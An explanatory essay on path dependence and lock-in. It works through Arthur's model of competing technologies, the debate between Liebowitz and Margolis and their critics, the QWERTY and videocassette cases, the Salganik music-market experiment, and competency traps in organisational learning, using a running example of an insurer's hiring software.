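# Path dependence and lock-in when optimisation spreads across workflows, departments and markets

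## What path dependence, lock-in and local optimisation mean

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, because early choices have consequences that reinforce them. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, largely to explain why technical standards such as the typewriter keyboard outlast the conditions that produced them. Organisational researchers later used it to explain why firms keep routines that no longer serve them. Such a process can lead to lock-in, in which people keep using a method even if a better one exists, because anyone who switched alone would be worse off or because switching alone is impossible. The process can begin with local optimisation, which means improving one task, team or firm by its own measure without considering the effect on the whole.

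### A hiring tool

In an invented case, an insurance company's hiring team receives 4,000 applications for its spring intake and needs three weeks to draw up a shortlist. It buys software that scores every applicant from 0 to 100, reads only the top fifty applications, and finishes in four days. Finance then starts using the scores to set starting salaries, the training department uses them to assign new staff to courses, and a planning group includes them in its forecast of who will leave. Rival insurers buy the same product, partly because recruiters who change jobs already know it. Applicants learn which phrases score well and put them in their CVs. In the fourth year, somebody on the hiring team shows that a two-hour work test picks better claims handlers, but the company keeps using the scores even though everyone agrees that the test is better.

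The purchase was a local optimisation. The team measured itself by days to shortlist, and the software did very well on that measure. Nobody could have counted what finance would have to rebuild if the scores disappeared, because finance had not yet built anything that relied on them.

What came next was increasing returns to adoption: the more people have adopted a method, the more it pays the next adopter. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on the economic history of the subject, traces such returns to both sides of a market. Producers learn as they make more of a thing, so it gets cheaper or better, and users gain from the number of other users. The rival insurers get both benefits. A vendor with forty customers has corrected more faults than a vendor with two, and a recruiter who trained at one firm can start work at the next without a course. (In the economist W. Brian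 Arthur's model of competing technologies, returns of this kind let chance early adoptions decide which one everybody ends up with.)

Switching costs are what people give up when they move from one method to another, including retraining, lost output and coordination work. Some last longer than others. Puffert calls durable equipment the most trivial source of path dependence. A firm keeps an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it, but the effect ends when the machine wears out. The effect lasts longer when parts have to fit one another. Railways replace track and wheels at different times, and every replacement has to fit what is still in use, so a track gauge can outlast all the equipment that first used it. The insurer's software licence is like the machine, because the company can drop it when it expires. The pay bands, course lists and forecasts are more like the track,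 because the company revises them in different years and each revision has to fit the others, which still use scores.

As the case spreads from one workflow to several departments and then to a market, who could end it changes. In the second month, the head of the hiring team could have cancelled the software and accepted a few slow weeks. Once finance, training and planning depend on the scores, only an executive with authority over all of them can order a switch, and the order has to cover four changes at once. Nobody has that authority over the market. An insurer that drops the scores still receives CVs that applicants wrote to score well, and still hires recruiters who have never read an unranked pile of CVs.

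### From open choice to lock-in

Most early research dealt with whole markets. *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009) applied the theory to single organisations. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch began from four properties that Arthur had ascribed to path-dependent processes: nobody can predict the outcome, several outcomes are possible, the people involved cannot get out, and the result is inferior. They pointed out that these properties do not all hold at the same time. Nobody can foresee the outcome at the start, but it is easy to foresee once everybody is stuck with it. A choice may also be efficient for years and become inferior only when something better appears. They therefore divided the process into three phases.

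In the first phase, preformation, the choice is open, although rules, habits and culture already favour some options. Then some event sets off a feedback. Arthur treated such events as small and random. Sydow and colleagues doubt that this holds for organisations. They cite the contest between videocassette formats, where they think the decisive event was Matsushita's agreement with major Hollywood studios, which was neither small nor random. Even a large event does not settle the result. If finance had never asked for the scores, the insurer's purchase might have led nowhere.

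The second phase, formation, starts when a self-reinforcing mechanism takes hold, that is, a feedback in which using a method makes further use of it more attractive. Options narrow and reversal gets harder, but people can still choose. Sydow and colleagues name four such mechanisms:

- Coordination: the more people follow a rule, the better each can anticipate the others and the cheaper it is to work together.
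- Complementarity: two practices are each worth more if the other is also in place, as with hiring by score and paying by score.
- Learning: people get faster and more accurate at what they repeat, which can end in a competency trap, where a familiar inferior method outperforms a superior one that nobody has yet learned.
- Adaptive expectations: people adopt what they expect others to adopt, because they want to be on the winning side or fear looking like outsiders.

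Dislike of uncertainty, selective perception and the defence of a power base can drive the same loops, even if nobody calculates a return.

In the third phase, lock-in, people reproduce the pattern even when they know of a better one, and newcomers have to adopt it. Usually some mixture of beliefs, norms and resources holds it in place. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) summarises a study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation with extra-long working hours. Recruiting routines, project pricing, the timing of internal meetings and the tables for calculating costs all came to be based on the long hours, and each adjustment made the hours harder to shorten. One organisation is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the sequence in the hiring case, where other practices grow around the first one until they hold it in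 place, has occurred in at least one real organisation.

### The corridor and the rationality shift

The keyboard is an extreme case of lock-in, because a typist in an office of QWERTY machines has practically no alternative. Sydow and colleagues describe lock-in within organisations as a corridor that leaves some room to move, because people interpret the patterns they follow. A core stays fixed while the practice around it varies. For example, one recruiter reads the top fifty applications, another reads eighty, and a third lets in anyone a colleague vouches for, but all three start with the score.

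Managers can also give orders, which market participants cannot do to one another, but it is uncertain how much this helps. The 2020 paper cites a computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau in which formal authority at first restrained the self-reinforcing process but gradually lost its influence, and lock-in still occurred, though late. A simulation's results follow from its assumptions, and Schreyögg is one of the theory's founders, so this is stronger evidence that hierarchy can fail than that it usually does.

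Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010) argue in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?* that lock-in is only a temporary stabilisation and that people strategically manipulate the self-reinforcing mechanisms. A software vendor that gave business schools free licences so that graduates started work already trained on its product would fit this description. Sydow and colleagues reply that people act in every phase, since a lock-in that nobody re-enacted would fade away, but that their room for action shrinks and breaking out normally takes an outside perspective or an external shock. Both sides accept that no path lasts for ever, but they disagree about how long a lock-in can last and whether insiders can end it.

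An organisation can be locked in without being worse off. Sydow and colleagues use the term "rationality shift" for the point at which a once-beneficial pattern becomes harmful because circumstances have changed. The insurer could be locked into its scores for ten years without harm, so long as it kept hiring the kind of claims handlers the software is good at finding. If it then automated routine claims and needed negotiators, relying on the scores would lead it to hire the wrong people. Sydow and colleagues cite Kodak and Polaroid, which failed to master the change to digital photography, as real examples. They also claim that such a reversal is only a matter of time. Their examples can't establish this, since researchers study Kodak because it failed and have no reason to write a case study of a locked-in firm whose circumstances never changed.

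### Why "history matters" is too weak

Sydow and colleagues found more than eighty papers that referred to path dependence in three leading journals from 1995 to 2008. They judged that most organisation research used the term as a metaphor for any influence of the past. Every decision has a past, so the term used this way applies to all decisions and cannot distinguish between them.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, makes the same complaint from the perspective of formal modelling and adds that history may affect what happens next without affecting the eventual outcome. In his example, the discovery of gold influenced which regions of the American West people settled first, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California without it. Similarly, if every insurer would have ended up with the same software whichever firm bought it first, the order of purchases affected only when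 each insurer adopted it.

Page also argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. A budget that covers only one system can also produce it by ruling out the alternatives. Sydow and colleagues, by contrast, make a self-reinforcing mechanism part of the definition. Page wants to classify every way the past can affect the present, while they want to explain one puzzling kind of rigidity. Their narrower definition has the advantage that a researcher can show that a given case doesn't meet it. To claim path dependence under this definition, a researcher has to show that a practice has persisted and that the organisation cannot adopt a better alternative, then reconstruct the mechanism, then look for the event that triggered it. The claim fails if there is no mechanism. Sydow and colleagues expect that most decisions and routines won't qualify, and call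 path dependence "more the exception than the rule".

Path dependence also differs from other reasons why organisations stay as they are because it requires a mechanism. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Schreyögg and Sydow, 2011) compares these reasons in detail.

Sunk costs are past expenses that no later decision can recover. A director who keeps the software because the company paid £300,000 for it is counting money that is gone whatever she does. In textbook economics, she should ignore that money, but she should still count the cost of rebuilding the pay bands, because it lies ahead.

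Escalating commitment is the habit of putting more resources into a failing course, often to avoid admitting a mistake. If the software had produced poor shortlists from the first week and the director had defended it to save face, that would be escalating commitment rather than path dependence, which begins with something that works. The distinction is not sharp, since Schreyögg and Sydow concede that escalating commitment also reinforces itself.

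Structural inertia is the general tendency of organisations to change slowly because of the routines they set up to be reliable. An insurer that still uses a paper form from 1980 because nobody revises forms is inert, but people were never drawn to the form by a growing benefit. Imprinting means that conditions at the founding of an organisation leave a lasting mark. If a former army officer founded the insurer and introduced selection boards, the pattern was complete on the first day and then persisted. By contrast, when the hiring team bought its software, nobody could have described the arrangement that finance, training and the rival firms would later build around it.

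### Inefficient for whom, and compared with what

Theorists disagree about whether the definition of path dependence should include inefficiency. Some hold that path dependence concerns only how an outcome came about, not how good it is. Sydow and colleagues include at least potential inefficiency, arguing that a rigid organisation cannot respond if something better appears. This criterion is easy to meet, since any rigid practice might become a bad one, and they accept that when the harm is still in the future, a researcher can offer good reasoning but not proof.

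They also insist that anyone who calls a lock-in inefficient must name a base of reference, which may be a group, a department, the organisation or the whole field. An improvement measured at one level can disappear at the next level up. The four-day shortlist is efficient for the hiring team, but it may be wasteful for the company if the people it finds leave within a year. Across the industry, it may do little except reward skill at writing CVs.

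Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), the best-known critics of the economic theory, argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that an existing choice should be compared with a feasible alternative, given what people knew and what switching would cost. Suppose the work test would save the insurer £200,000 a year and switching would cost £600,000 at once. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, five years of savings are worth about £866,000 today, so staying with the scores is a mistake. If the company expects to replace its whole hiring system in three years, the savings are worth about £545,000, so staying is correct, even though the work test is the better method in both cases.

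On this basis, Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. First-degree path dependence does no harm, as when two products were equally good and chance picked one. Second-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people regret but could not have foreseen, as when the evidence for the work test appeared only after the purchase. In third-degree path dependence, or remediable inefficiency, people missed a better option that was both known and attainable. Only this third degree contradicts the standard economic view that rational behaviour leads to efficient results, and they think it is rare.

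The weak point in their rule is the cost of coordination. If getting every insurer and applicant to change together would cost more than the change is worth, they conclude that no feasible alternative existed. Without independent figures for those costs, almost any lock-in could be judged to have had no feasible alternative, because the fact that nobody has changed would itself count as evidence that changing would cost more than it is worth. Puffert makes a different objection. He notes that the economists who introduced the term "lock-in" used it for stable outcomes that people cannot remedy, often because nobody could foresee the payoffs in time, so a shortage of remediable cases does not count against them. He adds that the three degrees leave out how gains and losses are divided. The vendor whose product becomes the standard collects the profits and its competitors do not, even where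 the industry as a whole could have done no better.

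## How early adoption can decide which method wins

The dispute between Puffert and the critics over remediable lock-in goes back to a small mathematical model. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) asked what happens when two new methods compete to replace an old one and both improve as people adopt them. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, publication took six years and fourteen rewrites because the idea challenged economic orthodoxy so strongly. The journal version came out in 1989, and Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, reports more than 13,000 citations for it.

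### Buyers in a queue

Arthur imagined two types of buyer in equal numbers, arriving one at a time in random order. They could be insurers replacing old hiring systems, with large insurers preferring product A and small insurers preferring product B. Each insurer keeps its old system until that system fails, must then choose a replacement immediately, and never switches. No vendor advertises or cuts prices. The benefit a buyer gets depends on how many others bought the same product earlier, and later sales do not affect it.

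Puffert gives a numerical example. A large insurer gets a benefit of 10 points from system A and 8 from system B, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the same system. A small insurer gets 8 from A and 10 from B, plus the same 0.1 per earlier buyer. The first few buyers choose the system they prefer. Suppose that 50 insurers have bought A and 25 have bought B when a small insurer's system fails. A now offers it 8 + 5 = 13 points and B offers 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, so it buys A. Its preference for B is worth 2 points and each sale in A's lead is worth 0.1, so any lead of more than 20 outweighs the preference. From then on, both large and small insurers buy A, and each purchase lengthens its lead.

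Only the order in which the insurers choose is random. It is random in Arthur's sense, since he defines "historical small events" as whatever lies outside an observer's knowledge, which here means the dates on which the old systems fail. Those dates have causes, and someone with every insurer's maintenance records could work out the winner in advance. Knowing all the preferences and payoffs would not be enough to do so without the dates.

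### Why one product takes everything

A's lead over B starts at zero. It goes up by one when a large insurer buys and down by one when a small insurer buys, and the two are equally likely, so the lead moves like a running score of coin tosses. Mathematicians call this a random walk. When the lead reaches 21 in either direction the coin-tossing stops, because everyone now buys the same product. Arthur calls such a limit an absorbing barrier. (At a lead of exactly 20 the two products are worth the same to the buyer who has to give up a preference, and the figures here assume that the buyer sticks to it.)

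A walk of this kind reaches one barrier or the other with probability one. With barriers at 21, this takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 purchases. A single early sale raises A's chance of winning only from 50 to 52 per cent, but a lead of ten raises it to 74 per cent. Preferences also affect the odds. If large insurers got only 6 from B to begin with, B would need a lead of more than 40 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of more than 20 to win over the small ones. A would then win about 66 per cent of the time. An observer can calculate these odds but cannot predict which method will win in a particular market.

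Increasing returns cause this. Without the extra 0.1 per sale, large insurers would always buy A and small ones B, and chance differences would average out. A's share would typically be within about 5 percentage points of half after 100 purchases, and within half a point after 10,000. Under diminishing returns, each sale makes a method less attractive to the next buyer. If one method gets far enough ahead, both types of buyer choose the other, which pushes the lead back towards zero. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites.

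Sydow and colleagues started from four properties that Arthur identified in markets with increasing returns. The outcome is unpredictable, because knowing supply and demand is not enough to forecast market shares. It is non-ergodic, meaning that different sequences of small events can lead to different final outcomes. It is inflexible, because once a product has locked in, a small subsidy to its rival does not change any purchases, and the subsidy needed to change them keeps growing. It is also potentially inefficient, because the market may leave a better method unused.

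Puffert also says that two methods can share the market if the gains from adoption run out. In his example, if each product stopped improving after its first twenty buyers, adoption could never add more than 2 points, and no insurer would ever have reason to give up its preference. If improvement stopped at fifty buyers, both products would survive as long as each had reached thirty. So before predicting that one method will take the whole market, one needs to know how long a method keeps improving with use and compare that with how strongly people differ in what they want.

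### When everyone picks the worse method

The example so far can't show inefficiency, because neither result is better for everybody. Small insurers are disappointed if A wins, and large insurers are if B wins. Arthur therefore gave a second example in which all buyers are alike. Product A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A. Product B is worth only 4 at first, but it gains 0.3 for each earlier buyer of B.

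The first insurer compares 10 with 4 and buys A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also buys A. B stays at 4 because nobody tries it, so the hundredth insurer compares 19.9 with 4. The result is the same whatever order the insurers choose in. The table compares it with what would have happened if everyone had bought B.

| Number of buyers | Latest buyer's payoff, all A | Latest buyer's payoff, all B | Total, all A | Total, all B |
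|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 31 | 13 | 13 | 356.5 | 263.5 |
| 61 | 16 | 22 | 793 | 793 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 33.7 | 1,495 | 1,885 |

The thirty-first buyer would do equally well on either path, and everyone after that would do better on B. The first thirty buyers would together be 93 points worse off on B than on A, so B gives the higher total only beyond 61 buyers. With 100 buyers, it is ahead by 390. Each insurer chooses the best payoff available when its turn comes, so none makes a mistake. Together they still lose the 390 points, because the early buyers would have had to accept lower payoffs to bring about improvements that only later buyers would enjoy.

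### Foresight, ownership and promotion

A gap of 390 points is also a business opportunity, and Liebowitz and Margolis based their criticism of Arthur on such opportunities. If someone knows that B will be better and can acquire it, they can pay the first buyers to take it and recover the money from later ones.

With Arthur's numbers, subsidising early buyers would be cheap for the vendor of B. A is worth 10 to the first insurer and B is worth 4, so the vendor has to pay that insurer 6 to make the offers equal. A is still worth 10 to the second insurer because nobody has bought it, but B is now worth 4.3, so a subsidy of 5.7 is enough. By the twenty-first buyer, B is worth 10 without a subsidy, and the vendor has paid out 63 in total. After that, it can charge for B's growing advantage. If 100 insurers buy B, those charges could bring in as much as 948.

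A's vendor might fight back, of course. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this in a version where firms choose between two towns and the landowners bid for the first arrivals. An owner can profitably spend up to the whole value that the town will create, so the owner of the better site can always outbid the other. (They put the limits for 100 firms at 1,450 and 2,090. The second figure is a slip, since their own method gives 1,750, but the better site still wins.)

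Liebowitz and Margolis also question whether anyone would buy early. If payoffs only rise with adoption, every buyer should wait for someone else to go first. Arthur ruled this out by assuming that buyers have to choose when their old equipment fails. That is reasonable for a worn-out machine, but less so for a purchase that a firm can postpone. Liebowitz and Margolis think that in real markets an owner solves both problems by making it worthwhile to go first.

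The argument holds where there is an owner, because patents, copyright and land titles let the owner collect the later gains. Arthur explicitly assumed methods that were open to everybody and that nobody could price, which describes working practices much better than products. Nobody holds the rights to a way of screening applications, so nobody can profit from paying firms to replace the habit of reading only the top fifty with a better one.

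Liebowitz and Margolis tested their view on the contest between videocassette formats. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 with one hour of recording time. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that held more tape, and the VHS machines that the American company RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one in the United States by mid-1979. There is little support for the common belief that Betamax had the better picture. Of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, two favoured VHS, one favoured Betamax and one found no difference. So Betamax's two-year head start did not lock the market in, and buyers got the longer recording time they wanted.

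Positive feedback could still have played a part. Puffert cites research by Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly chose VHS because they saw others choosing it. Longer recording time can explain how VHS got ahead, and this imitation can explain why Betamax did not survive with a smaller market share. But the case refutes the story that chance left consumers with the worse machine.

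### Coordination effects

Sometimes the benefit of a method comes entirely from using the same one as other people. Arthur's example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once enough drivers keep to one side, the rest have an urgent reason to follow. Economists call this a coordination effect, and it can occur without any learning or fall in costs.

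Coordination requires people to guess what others will do, and the past helps them do so. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argues that shared experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. Even an arbitrary precedent is therefore useful, and people who rely on it have a good reason not to abandon it on their own.

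The effect of early adoption may be local. Puffert describes a study by Cowan and Gunby of farmers who can either spray chemicals or rely partly on insects that eat the pests. Spray drifts from neighbouring farms and kills these insects, so the second method works only if everyone nearby adopts it. The insects also spread between farms, so farmers benefit from matching their neighbours, whichever method they use. One district can therefore settle on spraying while another relies partly on insects. New pests, or pests that become resistant to the chemicals, have sometimes disrupted these local patterns.

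The need to coordinate complicates the argument from foresight. Liebowitz and Margolis consider a reading of Arthur's second example in which everybody's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, as it would with a technical standard. If insurers know the payoffs and expect more than thirty adopters, they can see that B is better. Everyone choosing B is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing alone. But if insurers have to choose without seeing one another's choices, everyone choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium, since an insurer that bought B alone would get 4. An insurer can know all the payoffs and still not know what the others will do. An owner who promotes B can give everybody a reason to expect it to win, so promotion may matter more than information.

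### Could anyone have known?

In Arthur's second example, the loss from buying A is third-degree, or remediable, only if somebody knew that B was better and could have acted on it, but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is very unlikely, because it means people passed up a chance to profit.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replies that the critics have made the category empty by definition. It covers only cases where people know they would gain from a change even after paying every cost of arranging it, and rational people would not stay in that position for long. David adds that what leads people into a poor equilibrium may differ from what keeps them there. At the start, the people who ought to coordinate may not exist yet, or may not know that their interests are connected. Once they are in the equilibrium, the obstacle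 is the cost of getting everyone to move together.

Liebowitz and Margolis's test is sensible for a government deciding whether to intervene today. It is less useful for judging the original choice, because that choice created some of the costs that now prevent a change, and people might have avoided them.

David argues that pioneers usually act sensibly, given their narrow view of what they are building. The engineers at Remington who prepared the first QWERTY typewriters for sale did not imagine manuals for touch-typing. Puffert notes that Kenneth Arrow restricted the model to cases where people have limited information in his introduction to Arthur's collected papers. David's videocassette example is less convincing. He says that neither side foresaw the importance of prerecorded films, but Rosenbloom told Puffert that firms expected a single format to win largely because they did foresee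 it.

Judging whether the better method won is harder when a method's quality depends on how much people have used it. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have beaten petrol cars if they had received the same development. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can refute such a claim, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned from decades more work on steam cars. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that petrol won because it was better, since a century of improvements to the petrol engine doesn't show how good an equally developed steam engine would have been.

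In Puffert's strongest case of inefficiency, people knew there was a better option. British railways kept moving coal in very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and produced a social return of about 24 per cent on the investment. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, regulations obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay compensation, and the savings depended on replacing a large share of the wagons together. They were replaced only after the state had nationalised both coal and the railways. Whether this counts as third-degree path dependence depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate, but the loss is hard to dismiss even if it was only second-degree.

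David wants governments to keep options open and pay for information before a market settles on one method. He does not want officials to pick winners, because he thinks they can foresee no more than the pioneers could. Waiting leaves people without a useful method, and he accepts that someone has to weigh this against the benefit of keeping options open.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Both sides have argued longest about the typewriter. David's 1985 article on QWERTY made path dependence widely known among economists. Puffert's account of it separates two claims that later writers often conflated, one about how QWERTY won and the other about whether it is worse than other layouts.

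Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in 1873 to stop his early machine's typebars from jamming. That machine soon went out of use, and some rivals had designed their keyboards for speed. According to David, QWERTY won largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on it first. Arthur's feedback operated here through training, as offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire trained typists, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had the machines.

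David also believed that the result was costly. August Dvorak had introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, and Arthur's 1983 paper repeated a report that Dvorak's layout was 35 per cent faster. David repeated a claim that retraining would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the evidence and found almost none that QWERTY is inferior. They showed that the dramatic figures came from dubious experiments, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent. Donald Norman, an ergonomics specialist, told Puffert that the advantage was closer to 10 per cent.

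Whether switching is worthwhile depends heavily on these differences. Suppose a typist needs 100 hours to regain her old speed and averages half of it in the meantime, so she loses 50 hours' worth of output. She never makes up that loss if the new layout makes her no faster, but if it makes her 5 per cent faster, she makes it up after 1,000 hours of typing, which takes a full-time typist less than a year and someone who types for an hour a day nearly three years.

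The encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes the best-known test of the Dvorak keyboard, in which Earle Strong retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. They took 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave equally able typists extra practice on QWERTY while the Dvorak group continued training. Dvorak showed no advantage in either typing speed or training speed. The QWERTY group makes the test persuasive because extra practice is likely to improve any typist's speed, and without that group researchers would credit the improvement to the keyboard.

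Puffert concludes that Liebowitz and Margolis are right about switching costs. On present evidence, QWERTY is at most mildly inferior and not worth replacing, and it does not show that markets make expensive mistakes. Claims that it causes a large loss rely on figures that proved unreliable when examined.

David's account of how QWERTY won has held up better, though nobody has proved it. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typewriter makers competed vigorously and that typists on other keyboards won well-known speed contests, and they inferred that makers moved to QWERTY because it worked best. But makers would also have moved to QWERTY if it simply had the most trained typists. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that makers of other keyboards could have removed this advantage by offering lessons with their machines, but they gave no evidence that makers did so in the years that mattered. Puffert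 thinks whether David is right depends on how much of the early teaching came from suppliers rather than independent schools, which neither side has measured.

### One market run eight times

The typewriter market ran only once, so nobody can check whether a different first typing school would have produced a different keyboard. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by running copies of the same market side by side. They built a website with 48 songs by bands almost nobody had heard of. Visitors who listened to a song had to rate it and could then download it free.

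The researchers ran two experiments, the first with 7,149 people and the second with 7,192 others, and assigned each visitor at random. About a fifth, or about 1,400 people in each experiment, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 visitors each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded.

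The eight worlds had different hits, which indicates that chance had a lasting effect. Salganik and colleagues measured how far a song's share of downloads differed between worlds, and compared this with the small difference that sampling alone produced between two random halves of the independent group. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves in both experiments. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular ones less so, in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the ranking was harder to overlook.

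Better songs still did better on average. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where listeners couldn't see one another's choices. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' share of downloads was the hardest to predict, because they became enormous hits in some worlds and were only fairly popular in others.

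That is close to what Arthur's model implies for methods that differ moderately in quality. It is also better evidence about chance than any single history, because the worlds had the same songs and the same starting point, and visitors were randomly assigned to them. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence. The researchers recruited visitors differently the second time, and the proportion of women rose from 36 to 74 per cent, so the change of audience may explain some of the increase. They doubt that it made much difference.

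The experiment did not test lock-in. Visitors could download as many songs as they liked, and a song did not get better as more people chose it. The typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded nothing. Inequality within the worlds levelled off well short of one song getting all the downloads. Visitors responded to information about other people's choices, which is a weaker force than a shortage of trained typists or compatible machines.

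In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers inverted the true popularity of the songs and showed the false figures to later visitors. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity became real over time for most songs. False reports of early adoption can therefore tip a market, which gives anyone who publishes the rankings some power over what later visitors choose.

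## How a method that works becomes a team's routine

Arthur's buyers kept choosing product A because nobody had used product B enough to make it good. A single team with no rivals can get stuck in the same way, because people get better at whatever they practise. But early buyers of B would have had to accept a worse product for the benefit of later buyers, whereas a team that learns a better method gets the later benefit itself, provided its members stay long enough. A team should therefore find it easier than a market to leave an inferior method, though researchers have proposed several reasons why it may still fail to.

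### Learning by repetition

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) use "routine" to mean any form, rule, procedure, convention or technology through which an organisation works. People repeat a routine when it meets their target and use it less when it misses. They look for alternatives mainly when results fall short of the target. If the insurer wants a shortlist within a week and the software produces one in four days, the hiring team has little reason to look further, even if another method would find better staff.

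A team can also credit a routine for success it didn't cause, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. In a year when every insurer is growing, almost any way of choosing staff will seem to work, and each team will become more attached to the one it happened to use. Experienced staff then teach the routine to newcomers, who learn what to do without living through the events that led to it. A recruiter who joins in the third year learns to read the top fifty applications but may never find out why the team chose that number.

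Repetition also improves the routine. Researchers found that in aircraft factories of the 1930s and 1940s, the labour cost of each airframe fell as more were built, roughly as Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe, Cₙ the cost of the nth, and a a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by about a fifth. Levitt and March report that the formula fits many products fairly well, although the rate at which costs fall varies widely. Most studies found that total output to date mattered more than the experience of individual workers, so a good part of the skill seems to belong to the organisation.

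On a curve of this shape, the design a factory has built most has an advantage. Suppose a new design needs 30 per cent less labour than the old one at the same level of experience. With *a* = 0.32, a factory that has built 100 units of the old design must build about 33 of the new one before a unit takes as little labour as the hundredth old one did.

### The competency trap

Suppose the insurer's claims team can choose between two methods. With the old one, it settles 60 claims in the first week and one more each week until it reaches 80. With the new one, it settles only 40 in the first week but two more each week until it reaches 120.

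| Week | Old method, team new to it | Old method, after 20 weeks' practice | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 11 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 21 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 31 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 41 | 80 | 80 | 120 |

If the team adopts the new method at once, it settles 20 fewer claims in the first week than it would have with the old method, 19 fewer in the second, and so on. The shortfall adds up to 210 claims before the new method catches up in week 21. If the team first spends twenty weeks on the old method, the weekly shortfall after the switch starts at 40 and shrinks by two a week, for a total of 420 claims. The extra practice on the old method doubles the shortfall, even though the new method is just as good as before.

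Switching would still leave the team ahead within a year. It makes up the lost claims by week 35 if it switches at once and by week 41 if it switches later. After a year, it is 650 claims ahead in the first case and 440 in the second. A team that knew these figures and could wait would not be locked in to the old method. But a team that judges by early results would keep the old method, because a five-week trial of the new one averages 44 claims a week, against 80 for the old one. So would a manager whose bonus depends on the next six months, because a team that switches late is still 390 claims behind after 26 weeks.

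Levitt and March describe the competency trap, in which good results with an old method keep people from practising a better one. The trap is less likely when people learn the new method quickly. If the claims team improved by four claims a week, for example, switching late would put it 220 claims behind before the new method caught up with the old. But the trap is more likely when a team quickly learns which method to prefer, because it drops the new method after a bad first week. Levitt and March also expect teams to replace an old routine if the new one has much greater potential, so the trap should mostly block moderate improvements.

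They cited the typewriter keyboard as a familiar example, two years before Liebowitz and Margolis showed how weak the evidence against QWERTY was. Their argument about the trap does not depend on that example.

### Why fast learners can know less in the end

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, describes a more general form of the trap. Exploitation is refining and using what an organisation already knows, and exploration is searching for and trying something new. Both need time and money, and exploitation tends to win because its results come sooner, are more certain and appear closer to the people doing the work. A claims handler who fills in a familiar form faster sees the benefit that afternoon. If she tests a new form, it may take months to find out whether it helped, and another team may get the benefit.

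March then simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. Each fact is randomly set to 1 or −1. For each fact, a person is equally likely to start with a belief of 1, a belief of −1 or no opinion, so the average person starts with no real knowledge. The organisation also has a "code", which represents the beliefs in its rules and training and starts with no opinion on any fact.

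In every period, a person whose belief differs from one in the code adopts the code's version with a fixed probability, the socialisation rate. The code also shifts towards the majority view among the people who have more facts right than it does, and shifts faster when more of them agree. Eventually everybody shares the beliefs in the code, including any false ones, and learning stops. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and counted how many facts the organisation finally had right.

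The organisation ended up knowing more when people learned slowly from the code, and it did best by far when the code also learned quickly from them. This is because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose a handler correctly believes that a certain kind of claim needs a site visit, but the manual says it does not. At a socialisation rate of 0.9, the chance that she still disagrees after three periods is one in a thousand. At 0.1, it is 73 per cent, so whoever revises the manual has time to notice that the handlers with the best records make site visits.

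Each person still gains by learning fast, because the code is usually more accurate than the average individual. March found that a mixture of fast and slow learners ended with more knowledge than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. The slow learners supplied most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners got most of the benefit before learning stopped. People have no obvious personal reason to learn slowly, so an organisation that leaves the choice to individuals may have too few slow learners.

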